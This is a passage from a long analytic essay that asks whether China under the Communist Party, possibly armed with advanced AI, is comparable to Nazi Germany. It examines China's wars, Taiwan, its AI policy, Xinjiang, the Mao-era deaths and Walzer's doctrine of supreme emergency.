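The People's Republic has no comparable record. Its closest equivalent to a German annexation was in Tibet, which had governed itself for nearly forty years when Chinese troops invaded in 1950. Kang and colleagues correctly list Tibet among the places the region accepts as Chinese, but territory that China "already claims" can therefore include places that once governed themselves. China also fought the United States in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and India, briefly, in 1962.

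China's last full-scale war began in February 1979, when its army invaded Vietnam, mainly to punish the Vietnamese for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, Beijing's ally in Cambodia. Tens of thousands of people died. Chinese troops captured several towns near the border, destroyed much of them, and withdrew within a month. Border clashes continued through the 1980s. The invasion was an act of aggression in support of one of the most murderous governments of the century. But China did not try to hold or rule Vietnam, whereas Hitler gave up conquered countries only when armies drove him out.

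Since then China has mostly used force on a small scale. In 1988 its navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a reef in the Spratly Islands. It has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and its coast guard rams Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the legal basis for most of China's claims there, and China ignored the ruling. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in a fight on the Indian border in June 2020. They fought with clubs and stones, partly because the two countries had agreed not to use guns near the border.

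China has settled many other borders peacefully. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005 and found Beijing offered compromises in 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land. Hitler also signed border agreements, but he broke the important ones within a few years.

Beijing also pursues individuals abroad. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million, about US$128,000, for activists living in countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia. In 2015 Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who published gossipy books about Chinese leaders, disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand. He turned up in Chinese custody, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. These cases show that the party thinks its control over critics extends beyond China's borders, and AI could help it find and frighten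 many more of them. So far, though, it has mainly targeted people with some connection to China and has not tried to police whole foreign populations.

China has been comparatively restrained with nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept a small force, with most warheads stored apart from their missiles, which fits the promise. It is now expanding that force. By early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, compared with around 3,700 in the American stockpile, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal would make it safer for Beijing to fight a conventional war, perhaps over Taiwan, but would still be smaller than America's.

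### Taiwan

Taiwan is the clearest case of Beijing openly intending to end a people's self-government. Taiwan's roughly 23 million people have elected their own president since 1996, and the Communist Party has never ruled them. A 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible. In surveys by National Chengchi University in Taipei, fewer than one in ten people want unification, whether soon or eventually.

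Kang and colleagues consider Taiwan a limited aim because other governments in the region accept that it is Chinese. That acceptance may matter in law and diplomacy, but it does not settle the moral question. Walzer's doctrine protects political communities, and Taiwan has its own government, army, elections and public life. Other governments cannot cancel the rights of Taiwan's people by agreeing that the island belongs to China. Roy reasonably concludes from the article's own wording that if China threatens the existence only of places it claims, it may well threaten Taiwan's.

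Hong Kong is the best guide to what would happen to Taiwan under Beijing's rule. Under a security law that Beijing imposed in 2020, the Hong Kong authorities have jailed opposition politicians and closed newspapers, and now let only approved "patriots" run for office. Hong Kong's people have kept their homes, jobs and religions. Taiwan could expect worse, because it would probably have lost a war first and far more of its people have lived as citizens of a democracy. Official statements have also become harsher. In white papers of 1993 and 2000, Beijing promised not to station troops or administrators on the island after unification, but its 2022 white paper left the promise out. That August, Lu Shaye, the Chinese ambassador to France, said on French television that the Taiwanese would be re-educated. Since 2024, legal guidelines have allowed Chinese courts to sentence leading supporters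 of independence to death.

This is close to the conquest of a small democracy imagined earlier. It meets the nature test on the loose reading but not on the strict one, because nobody has produced evidence that Beijing plans to exterminate, enslave or expel the Taiwanese. Walzer's later standard of communal death is harder to apply, because the answer depends on what re-education would involve. If it meant a new school curriculum, Taiwan would lose its freedom but probably survive as a community. The community might not survive mass detention and the taking of children from their parents, and Beijing's actions in Xinjiang are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

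China could threaten Taiwan without threatening other countries. It has never claimed the whole of the Philippines or Vietnam, so invading either would break with its past conduct. Such an invasion is still possible, and Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, has argued that Beijing might turn to one of them after subjugating Taiwan.

An AI advantage would also matter more against some countries than others. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even far more capable AI probably won't let a state seize much territory from a nuclear-armed one. To deter an attack, the defender needs only a reasonable chance of destroying a few of the attacker's cities, and if missile defenses became very good, the defender could smuggle bombs in instead. Fearon's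 argument applies to the United States and India, which have nuclear weapons. Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines and Japan have none of their own, and Japan and the Philippines rely on an American promise to defend them. If an AI-armed China would pose a real danger of conquest, these four countries would be most at risk.

### What Beijing says it wants from AI

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That same year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans in all areas. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that Altman's claim was just a sales pitch.

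The plans Beijing has published since then are mostly about the economy. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and a strong focus on applications. The AI+ plan, published that August, aims to spread AI through industry, health care and government, and sets a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" toward it. In People's Daily, the government's economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

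Chinese officials have taken the same position in diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. We would expect a country that is behind in AI and faces restrictions on buying chips to say this, so it is weak evidence of how generous Beijing would be if it were ahead.

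The government's use of its money and computers is better evidence. A state racing to build superintelligence would probably gather its scarce advanced chips into one or two enormous projects. Transformer found no concerted effort to do this as of spring 2026. Investment was also far smaller than in America. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

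Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AI than their government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The army's doctrine has also called for years for preparing for "intelligentized" war, which relies on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the military. That may be true, but their models are available to anyone, and in February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed off a military vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model.

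So the Chinese state shows little sign of trying to gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence, which counts against the idea that it plans to rule the world that way. But this is not evidence of how the party would behave if it gained such an advantage anyway. Officials who think of AI as a kind of electricity have had no reason to decide what they would do with a weapon that nobody could resist, and they could quickly change their view of AI if American systems convinced them that such a weapon was coming. The Cairo Review warns that this belief could also lead them to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American companies depend on.

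### From repression at home to aggression abroad

Many warnings about Chinese AI rely heavily on the word "authoritarian". Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, objects that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others. It argues that what matters is whether a state is aggressive, and that the United States is much more aggressive than China. It cites Vietnam, the wars after the September 11 attacks and, more recently, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland.

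The logical point is correct. Franco's Spain was a brutal dictatorship for decades after its civil war and conquered none of its neighbors, while democracies have built empires and started wars. America has also used force abroad far more often than China since 1979. But the article calls China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor" and never mentions Taiwan. A country may also have been restrained in the past partly because it was weak, and the article is responding to an argument about a China that is no longer weak.

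There are better reasons to connect how a state is governed with how it behaves abroad. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the American political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that how likely a dictatorship is to start an international conflict depends on whether anyone inside the regime can punish the leader for a bad decision. In some dictatorships senior civilians can, and they restrain him because they tend to be skeptical of war. In military juntas this power belongs to officers, who are readier to use force. In personalist regimes nobody can reliably restrain or remove the leader, and the men who become leaders also tend to be unusually willing to fight.

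Weeks tested this with new measures of regime type and found that dictatorships differ greatly in how belligerent they are. Civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. This supports Current Affairs's case against treating every autocracy as a likely aggressor. It also means the important question about China is what kind of dictatorship it is.

*Jessica Weeks*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of the scholar, describes Mao and Saddam Hussein as stereotypical dictators, with no one to check them. After Mao's death the party moved toward collective leadership, with term limits and an expectation that leaders would retire. It came to look much more like what Weeks calls a "machine", a regime in which civilian elites have real influence. Xi has reversed much of this. He abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and began a third term as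 party leader in 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including one of the two vice-chairmen of its military commission, and in January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other. With so many top commanders expelled or under investigation, those who remain are not in a good position to tell Xi that a war is a bad idea.

On Weeks's theory, then, China is probably more likely to start a conflict than it was twenty years ago. This only partly answers the objection, because her study is about how often states start military conflicts, most of which are far smaller than a world war. Many personalist dictators have attacked a neighbor over territory or prestige without planning to destroy its people. Collective leadership does not guarantee peace either, since China invaded Vietnam after Mao's death.

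Roy suggests that protecting the regime at home can also lead to bullying abroad. He thinks Mao entered the Korean War largely because he feared that an American ally on the border would put political pressure on his new government. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, Beijing punished it with trade restrictions. In their book on Xi's political thought, Tsang and Cheung (2024) conclude that Xi values his hold on power above everything else, including China's rise, and that he will choose cooperation or war with America depending on which keeps him in power.

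If they are right, a decisive advantage might make Xi either more aggressive or less. It would remove the main thing that now restrains him, since a war he was certain to win would not endanger his rule, but it would also remove his main reason to fear foreigners. Hitler, who repeatedly risked his regime on wars he did not have to fight and eventually lost it, is a poor model for a ruler who calculates like this.

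### What people could have known about Hitler

The most serious objection to these reassurances is that people said similar things about Hitler. David Lloyd George, who had led Britain in the First World War, visited him in 1936 and told newspaper readers that the new Germany did not envision intimidating Europe with an army. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied on once he had given his word.

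Hitler worked hard to create this impression. In May 1933 he told the German parliament that he wanted peace and had no wish to turn Poles or Frenchmen into Germans. In May 1935 he said that Germany did not intend to annex Austria, and in September 1938 he called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. A count of phrases in his public speeches at that time would have found a great deal about peace, equality and national honor, so the method Kang and colleagues use could have failed badly in the 1930s.

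Hitler's peaceful message was also meant for Germans. On November 10, 1938, he told a private gathering of German journalists that circumstances had forced him to talk for years almost only about peace. This weakens the claim that a government must mean what it teaches its own people. But Hitler also feared that Germans had come to believe him, and he wanted the press to prepare them for war. Pekingnology is therefore right that peaceful propaganda can constrain a government, though in Germany it did not delay anything for long. A similar change in what Beijing tells its public, from national recovery to the conquest of foreigners, would be one of the more useful warning signs.

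*Mein Kampf* was much better evidence than the speeches. Hitler had published it in two volumes in 1925 and 1926, before he had power or much reason to be careful. He wrote that merely restoring Germany's borders of 1914 would be absurd, and that Germany must take new land in the east, chiefly from Russia and the states on its border. He also wrote that only soil could be Germanized, never people. This made his promise of 1933 less reassuring, because if he wanted land where Poles lived but did not want to make them into Germans, it was reasonable to ask where they would go.

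*Mein Kampf* calls Jews a poison and a parasite, and in one passage Hitler wishes that Germany had held twelve or fifteen thousand of them under poison gas during the First World War. The book does not contain a plan for the Holocaust, and historians still disagree about when Hitler decided on one. In April 1933 Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, sent London a long dispatch that summarized the book and warned that Hitler had not abandoned its aims. Many others never read it or assumed that office would moderate him. Until 1939 the only English translation was an abridged one that left out much of the worst material.

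German policy should have removed most of the doubt. By the end of 1938, the government had stripped Jews of citizenship, sterilized hundreds of thousands of people it considered hereditarily unfit, and organized a nationwide pogrom. In January 1939 Hitler told parliament that a new world war would end in the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe. Two months later he took Prague, seizing for the first time a large population that he could not pretend was German. Chamberlain then gave up appeasement. The evidence had been available for years, but the people who misjudged Hitler had mostly ignored or discounted it.

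No comparable Chinese text has come to light. Xi's published works run to several volumes, and their grandest claims are about national rejuvenation and the contest between socialism and capitalism. In a speech in January 2013, he told senior party members that socialism would eventually win and that China was laying the foundation for a future in which it would be dominant. This is a challenge for Kang and colleagues, because a rare statement to insiders may reveal more than a thousand routine ones in People's Daily. But Xi's claim is about which system will prevail, not about taking land from foreign peoples or getting rid of them.

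The closest Chinese equivalent to *Mein Kampf* is a speech that is probably a forgery. The Epoch Times, a newspaper with ties to the banned Falun Gong movement, published it in 2005 and attributed it to Chi Haotian, a former defense minister. The speaker proposes using biological weapons to clear America of its population so that Chinese people can settle there. Such a plan would pass even the strictest version of the nature test. But nobody has authenticated the speech, and nothing in China's known policy resembles it.

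The absence of such a document is weaker evidence than it looks, since the Nazis wrote Generalplan Ost in secret and only after the war had begun. A secret Chinese equivalent could already exist, or officials could write one later. But Rumbold did not need secret plans in 1933, because he had a book in which the head of government demanded other peoples' land, and he was watching that government start to carry out its ideas about race. A diplomat in Beijing today could report an open threat to Taiwan and a long record of bullying neighbors. He would have to look at how the party treats peoples already under its control to report anything closer to what Rumbold saw.

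## Ideology and the treatment of peoples under Chinese and Nazi rule

China's government classes about 125 million of its citizens as ethnic minorities. Its treatment of them is the best evidence of what the Communist Party does to peoples who cannot resist it. The evidence of the worst treatment comes from Xinjiang, the north-western home of some 11.6 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language.

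### What each regime believed about peoples

The Nazis thought descent fixed a person's worth. Under a decree of November 1935, anyone with three or more Jewish grandparents counted as a Jew, regardless of belief or way of life. Edith Stein had been a Catholic for twenty years when the Germans killed her at Auschwitz in 1942. The Nuremberg Laws also banned marriage between Jews and other Germans, because the Nazis regarded mixing as contamination. They did absorb some Slavs. In occupied Poland, the SS took thousands of children from their families and gave them to German ones, but only after examiners had judged them racially suitable.

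The Chinese Communist Party took its first ideas about ethnic groups from the Soviet Union. It sorted the population into 56 groups, the Han majority and 55 minorities, and gave the larger minorities "autonomous" regions. Real power stayed with the local party secretary, who was usually Han, but many minority children had schools in their own language, and their parents could have more children than Han couples. In Marxist theory, nations would merge in a distant communist future, but Xi Jinping has decided to pursue this now. Since 2014 he has promoted a single "Chinese nation" that includes all 56 groups, and he treats loyalty to a religion or an ethnic group as a security threat if it competes with loyalty to the party.

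Party officials in Xinjiang therefore think they can change the minds of the people they treat as enemies. In 2017 the region's Communist Youth League circulated a recording that described people chosen for re-education as having caught an ideological illness that needed hospital treatment. This language is degrading and resembles Nazi talk of infection, but the Nazis saw Jews as the disease itself rather than as patients to be cured.

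The National People's Congress made Xi's policy law on March 12, 2026, when it adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to three, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*. The law took effect on July 1 and requires schools, companies and government bodies to promote a "strong sense of community for the Chinese nation". The preamble of both drafts, which Wei's (2026) *Comparison Chart* sets beside the final text, describes China's peoples as blended in blood and alike in belief. Like the Nazis, the party appeals to blood, but it claims that China's peoples have already mixed, whereas the Nazis wanted to prevent mixing.

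*China ethnic unity law comes into force* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that China's ethnic unity law strengthens the position of Mandarin and lets China hold people abroad liable. The law also bans discrimination against any ethnic group, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), but critics give that ban little weight. *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation* (Nye, 2026) calls the law the final codification of a campaign "to erase minority identities".

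Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026) gives the official defense that the law protects minority languages while promoting a common one, and that the United States, Britain, France and Japan have had comparable policies. This defense has some merit, but governments that assimilated minorities by force have mostly come to regret it. Canada put about 150,000 indigenous children through residential schools, and in 2015 its own truth commission called the policy cultural genocide. Those schools are a closer precedent for what China is doing than anything in Nazi Germany.

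### How a people can die without a massacre

The main moral difference between forced assimilation and extermination is that victims of forced assimilation may be spared if they conform. A Uyghur who gives up Islam, speaks Mandarin and praises the party has some chance of being left alone, whereas a Jew in occupied Poland could give up everything and still be shot. People who survive can have children, outlive the government that persecuted them and sometimes recover what it took. Forced assimilation also implies that its victims could be the equals of everyone else, though only if they give up their identity.

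But a people can disappear even if none of its members are killed. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who invented the word "genocide" in 1944, used it to mean a coordinated plan to destroy "essential foundations of the life of national groups", according to The Conversation's *How an independent tribunal came to rule that China is guilty*. Those foundations included language and religion. An early draft of the UN Genocide Convention had a separate category for cultural genocide, which covered banning a language and destroying religious monuments. The final 1948 text dropped that category, although forcibly transferring a group's children to another group still counts as genocide.

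The exception makes sense, because taking a people's children can bring about what Walzer calls communal death without killing anyone.

### Detention in Xinjiang

In 2017 the authorities began sending Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims to what Beijing calls vocational education and training centers. The government has never published the total number of people sent there. Outside estimates rest on samples and leaks, and the first ones had little evidence behind them. In 2018 the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders estimated about a million by extrapolating from interviews with eight Uyghurs about their villages. Newsweek Japan published a figure of 890,000 the same year. Much better evidence appeared in 2022, when researchers released files hacked from Xinjiang police computers. The files include records on about 286,000 people in one county, almost its whole population, and indicate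 that more than 12 percent of the ethnic minority adults there were in some form of detention in 2018.

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, published its own assessment that August. OHCHR (2022) relied mainly on Chinese laws, statistics and court decisions, along with satellite images and 40 interviews. Twenty-six of the interviewees had been detained or had worked in Xinjiang's facilities. It used leaked documents only where other evidence supported them. OHCHR did not endorse any total, but it concluded that the centers had held a "substantial proportion" of the region's Uyghurs and other Muslims between 2017 and 2019.

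Former detainees told OHCHR that they were held for between two and 18 months, were not free to leave and did not see a lawyer. A leaked list from Karakax county gives the reasons for detaining 311 people, which include wearing a veil, applying for a passport and having too many children. OHCHR found the allegations of torture credible and said that the detentions "may constitute" crimes against humanity, but it did not use the word genocide.

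The Chinese government says that the centers were schools, that attendance was voluntary, and that all the trainees had "graduated" by the end of 2019. In its formal reply to OHCHR, quoted in WorldECR (2022), it complained that the assessment "wantonly smears and slanders China". It presents the whole campaign as a response to terrorism, and there had been real attacks. In 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming. The government says that Xinjiang has had no attacks since 2016. None of this explains why people could be sent to a camp for applying for a passport.

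Many of the camps may well have closed, but the prisons filled up at the same time. Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in 2017, ten times as many as in 2016, and many of them must still be in prison. Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026) is about Rahile Omer, who reportedly died at 23 while serving a 12-year sentence. In August 2026, four years after the UN assessment, Chinese Human Rights Defenders complained in *China* (2026) that Chinese officials had faced no serious scrutiny at the UN.

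### The fall in births

The fall in Uyghur births is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with Beijing's account. Assimilation alone would not require fewer Uyghurs to be born, since children who grew up loyal and speaking Mandarin would serve its purpose.

Official statistics show that Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, when the national rate was 10.48. In Hotan, which is 96 percent Uyghur, the rate fell from 20.94 to 8.58 in two years. In 2018 there were 243 sterilizations per 100,000 inhabitants in Xinjiang, compared with 32 in China as a whole. In one county in Hotan, officials planned to sterilize about a third of women of childbearing age.

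The government attributes the fall in the birth rate to urbanization, the decline of religious extremism, and a 2017 rule that gave Han and minority couples the same limit on children. Some of the fall probably comes from applying limits that officials had enforced loosely. But urbanization does not halve a birth rate in two years, and officials were sending people to the camps for having too many children. Several women also told OHCHR about forced abortions or forced insertion of contraceptive devices. OHCHR considered these accounts credible, though few.

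Chinese officials spoke of "optimizing" the population, and one academic, Liao Zhaoyu, wrote that the imbalance between minorities and Han in southern Xinjiang had become "unbelievably serious". They treated the size of a group as a problem in itself, as the Nazis did. In his 1942 paper on Generalplan Ost, Erhard Wetzel also proposed driving down birth rates in the East, but as part of a plan to remove tens of millions of people. The Uyghur population still grew from 10 million to 11.6 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses.

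### Who has called it genocide

On January 19, 2021, his last full day as American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo declared that China was committing genocide and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Antony Blinken, Joe Biden's nominee to replace him, agreed the same day, according to Axios' *U.S. declares China's actions against Uyghurs "genocide"* (2021). Pompeo's statement, quoted by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, accused China of the "forced assimilation and eventual erasure" of a minority. The State Department published no evidence. Foreign Policy later reported that the department's own lawyers had thought there was too little evidence to prove genocide.

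The Uyghur Tribunal's *Judgment* (2021) explains its reasoning in full. The tribunal was a panel of nine volunteers in London under Geoffrey Nice, a barrister who had prosecuted the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile group, requested it and provided its first funds. It had no legal power, and Beijing called it a "pseudo tribunal", according to the BBC's *China committed genocide against Uyghurs, independent tribunal rules*. But it was much more careful than its sponsors may have wanted. It heard witnesses in public and required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

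The panel found torture and many crimes against humanity, including rape, enforced sterilization, persecution and forcible transfer. It rejected the charge of extermination because it found no evidence of organized mass killing, and the charge of murder because it could not show that anyone had intended the deaths in custody. It also rejected the charge of enslavement, on the narrow ground that nobody had bought, sold or owned the people the state forced to work.

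The tribunal based its finding of genocide solely on the measures to prevent births. The Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part", and the tribunal decided that the relevant part was the Uyghurs who would now never be born. It relied on a projection by the German researcher Adrian Zenz that there would be between 2.6 and 4.6 million fewer Uyghurs by 2040 than otherwise. The members wrote that they would have preferred not to reach this finding, since most people understand genocide as mass murder.

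This reading of the Convention is defensible but stretched. Courts have normally looked for a threat to a substantial part of a living group, and making a group smaller is not obviously the same as destroying it. The projection may also be too high. China's national birth rate has since fallen below seven per thousand without mass sterilization, so Uyghur births would probably have dropped anyway.

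If the tribunal was right, both regimes committed genocide, but the word then covers both the gas chambers and a program of forced contraception. The tribunal's detailed findings are more useful for the comparison with Nazi Germany than its overall finding of genocide, because the strict versions of the nature test concern massacre, enslavement and expulsion. The tribunal found no massacre. The forced labor is closer to what Brian Orend means by enslavement than the tribunal's property test suggests. The forcible transfers of workers and villagers were serious but did not amount to driving a people from its land. Uyghurs have become a smaller share of Xinjiang's population, falling from over 75 percent in 1953 to about 45 percent today, largely because Han Chinese moved in.

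The treatment of children may matter most. By 2019 the authorities had placed 880,400 schoolchildren in boarding schools run by Han staff, and the tribunal was satisfied that the purpose was to eradicate their Uyghur identity. It declined to call this genocide, but only because the law was too undeveloped. By Walzer's standard of communal death, the boarding schools are stronger evidence than the fall in births.

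### Tibet and Hong Kong

The party tried out some of these methods in Tibet. Chen Quanguo ran the region from 2011 with dense policing and surveillance before Beijing moved him to Xinjiang in 2016. In 2023 three UN experts said that about a million Tibetan children were in state boarding schools that taught mainly in Mandarin. Beijing replied that the schools serve scattered rural families who choose them. International Campaign for Tibet (2026) argues that the new ethnic unity law advances "demographic homogenization".

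Tibetans also died in large numbers, though earlier, and the death toll is disputed. The exile government has long said that 1.2 million died as a result of Chinese rule. The British writer Patrick French went through the exiles' own records, found the figure unsupported, and suggested that a toll of up to half a million was more likely.

Repression in Hong Kong, by contrast, is ordinary dictatorship, and it adds almost nothing to the case for a Nazi parallel. A court there jailed 45 democratic politicians and activists in November 2024 for organizing an unofficial primary election, and in February 2026 the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai received a sentence of 20 years. The authorities punished these people for what they did, and have not tried to abolish Hong Kongers as a people or to reduce their numbers.

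### The dead of the Mao era

The famine of 1959 to 1961 accounts for the largest death toll on the Chinese side of any comparison. Estimates range from about 15 million to 55 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million deaths, and the Dutch historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The estimates vary so widely because local officials falsified their records and historians disagree about how many people would have died in normal years.

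Mao did not set out to starve anyone. He forced peasants into huge communes, and officials competed to report impossible harvests, which the state then used to set its demands for grain. His guilt is heaviest from the summer of 1959, when he purged his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the policy and continued with it. China exported more than four million tons of grain that year. Dikötter thinks that at least 2.5 million of the victims were beaten or tortured to death. Writers who believe that Mao wanted people to die often quote a remark of March 1959 about letting half the people die so that the other half could eat, but other historians reply that he was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects. Mao most plausibly acted with extreme recklessness, then refused to stop once he knew people were starving.

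In the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the killing was often deliberate. The American sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died. Some of the killing rested on something close to the Nazi idea of guilt by descent, because children inherited the class label of their parents or grandparents. In Dao county, in Hunan, militias and villagers killed more than 4,000 people in 1967, mainly landlords, rich peasants and their families, including infants. In Inner Mongolia, officials hunted for members of an imaginary separatist party, and by the government's own count more than 16,000 people died, most of them Mongols.

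Today's party has only partly taken responsibility for this. Its 1981 resolution on history called the Cultural Revolution a disaster and blamed Mao for it, but it ranked his achievements above his mistakes and mentioned the famine only in a few words about serious losses. The party still hangs Mao's portrait over Tiananmen Square, whereas Germany banned the Nazi party. Xi, whose father Mao purged, has made criticism harder. Since 2021, anyone who defames the party's heroes and martyrs can go to prison for up to three years.

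Even so, these deaths are weak evidence of what the party would do to foreigners. Most of the famine's victims were Han peasants, whom no doctrine had singled out to be killed. The famine does show how many people a government can kill by accident when nobody may tell the leader that he is wrong. That should worry anyone who expects the same party to control superintelligence, but the worry is about incompetence and secrecy, and Nazism became the standard of comparison for other reasons.

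### AI in policing and censorship

Computers were central to the campaign in Xinjiang. A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data from checkpoints, phones and cameras and flagged people for the police to investigate. It still relied on many people. By the government's own figures, 1.1 million officials "paired up" with 1.6 million local people and regularly stayed in their homes. Women told OHCHR of sexual harassment by these officials, and families could not pray during the visits.

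Newer AI could do some of that work. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to find politically sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Older censorship software mostly matched keywords, which people learned to avoid with jokes and allusions that a language model can recognize. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help designing a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. That December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing models to monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. In February 2026 OpenAI described an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user sought help with reports on a campaign to intimidate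 critics overseas.

These reports come from American companies and media and from an Australian institute that has long been critical of Beijing. Several of them concern proposals and prototypes, so it is hard to tell how much of the technology is in daily use. The reports fit Amodei's argument that AI removes a dictator's need for willing helpers, at least for surveillance. But they describe better tools for the same purposes, and nothing in them suggests that those purposes have become more murderous.

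### The Holocaust parallel

In a July 2020 letter to the Chinese ambassador, the British Jewish leader Marie van der Zyl listed resemblances to Nazi Germany: people forced onto trains, religious men having their beards trimmed, women being sterilized, and the "grim spectre of concentration camps". That December, Britain's chief rabbi, Ephraim Mirvis, wrote in The Guardian that he could no longer keep silent about the Uyghurs, citing the long history of Jewish persecution. Both recognized early warning signs and thought that Jews in particular had a duty to speak out, though neither claimed that China had built another Auschwitz.

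The Uyghur Tribunal quoted van der Zyl's letter and then rejected such comparisons as well-intentioned but "unhelpful". It said that China lets detainees back into society, sometimes after only three to six months, though it often detains them again. In the tribunal's view, the Nazis never intended to let Jews in the camps return to society. It added that Chinese officials encourage Han men to marry Uyghur women, which no Nazi would have contemplated. The tribunal had also heard that women who refused could go to prison, but even a coercive marriage policy shows a different aim from that of the Nazis.

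Uyghurs have invoked both the Holocaust and the Soviet gulag to describe their treatment. Rushan Abbas, an activist in Washington whose sister is in prison in Xinjiang, often invokes the promise "never again". Gulbahar Haitiwaji, who spent more than two years in detention, expected the guards to execute her but came to believe that the camps' method was "not to kill us in cold blood, but to make us slowly disappear". The French title of her memoir calls her a survivor of the Chinese gulag. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum used her phrase in the title of its 2021 report on the Uyghurs, which warned of possible genocide but did not call the persecution a second Holocaust.

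Van der Zyl's case is stronger if China is compared with prewar Germany. The Nazi concentration camps held about 50,000 people at their prewar peak in November 1938, and Xinjiang's camps held many times that number. Ton Zwaan, a Dutch scholar of genocide, told the tribunal that the Nazis took more than seven years to move from persecuting Jews to deciding to murder them, so the absence of killing today does not rule it out later. The warning is fair, but China has now had more than nine years. In that time it has released many detainees, imprisoned others, and written assimilation into law. It has fully controlled Xinjiang throughout and could have killed far more people if it had wanted to.

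### What Xinjiang predicts for other peoples

The comparison with Nazi Germany mostly fails on ideology. The party's doctrine has a place for Uyghurs, as obedient Chinese, and does not put them outside humanity in the way Margalit thinks Nazi racism did. The party's conduct is closer to the Nazis' than Beijing's defenders admit. It has locked up a large part of a people without trial, taken children from their families and prevented births on a huge scale. This still falls short of the nature test, read strictly, because there has been no massacre or expulsion, although the forced labor leaves some room for argument. It probably meets Walzer's standard of communal death, as a threat to the Uyghurs.

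The party may not pose the same threat to peoples it does not regard as Chinese. It is remaking Uyghurs and Tibetans because it insists that they are Chinese. It says the same of the Taiwanese, who have good reason to study its conduct in Xinjiang closely. It does not say this of Americans, Indians or Japanese, and nothing in its doctrine calls for turning them into Chinese people or reducing their numbers. A China that dominated those countries might bully and censor them and punish their dissidents. But predicting that it would treat them as it has treated the Uyghurs requires assuming that it would acquire a reason it does not now have.

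## Whether greater power can make up for lesser malice

The comparison with Nazi Germany fails mainly on aims and ideology, but its supporters can accept this and still defend the comparison. They may say that the Nazis were far more murderous than the Chinese Communist Party is today, but that other countries were able to stop them. If superintelligence made a less murderous regime impossible to stop, the world might have as much to fear from that regime as it did from the Nazis.

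Appealing to greater power is the best way to repair the argument, because it doesn't require evidence of a Chinese Generalplan Ost. But it works only if the nature test concerns the harm to expect from an enemy rather than the enemy's character, and only if the expected harm is comparable to that from Nazi Germany.

### Character or harm

Walzer's description of Nazism supports both the reading that a supreme emergency depends on the enemy's malice and the reading that it depends on the consequences of the enemy's victory. He calls Nazism "evil objectified in the world", which describes its nature. But he also calls the consequences of its final victory "immeasurably awful", and a ruler with milder intentions might cause equally awful consequences. His later essay "Emergency Ethics" defines a supreme emergency without mentioning the enemy, as one in which "our deepest values and our collective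 survival are in imminent danger".

Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the doctrine could therefore cover dangers that nobody intends, such as asteroids and epidemics. He imagines poor farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu virus is about to spread from the farmers to everyone else. The farmers don't know this, and there is no time to explain it to them. The virus would nearly wipe out another community, which can save itself only by doing something normally forbidden, such as force-feeding the farmers drugs that will kill some of them.

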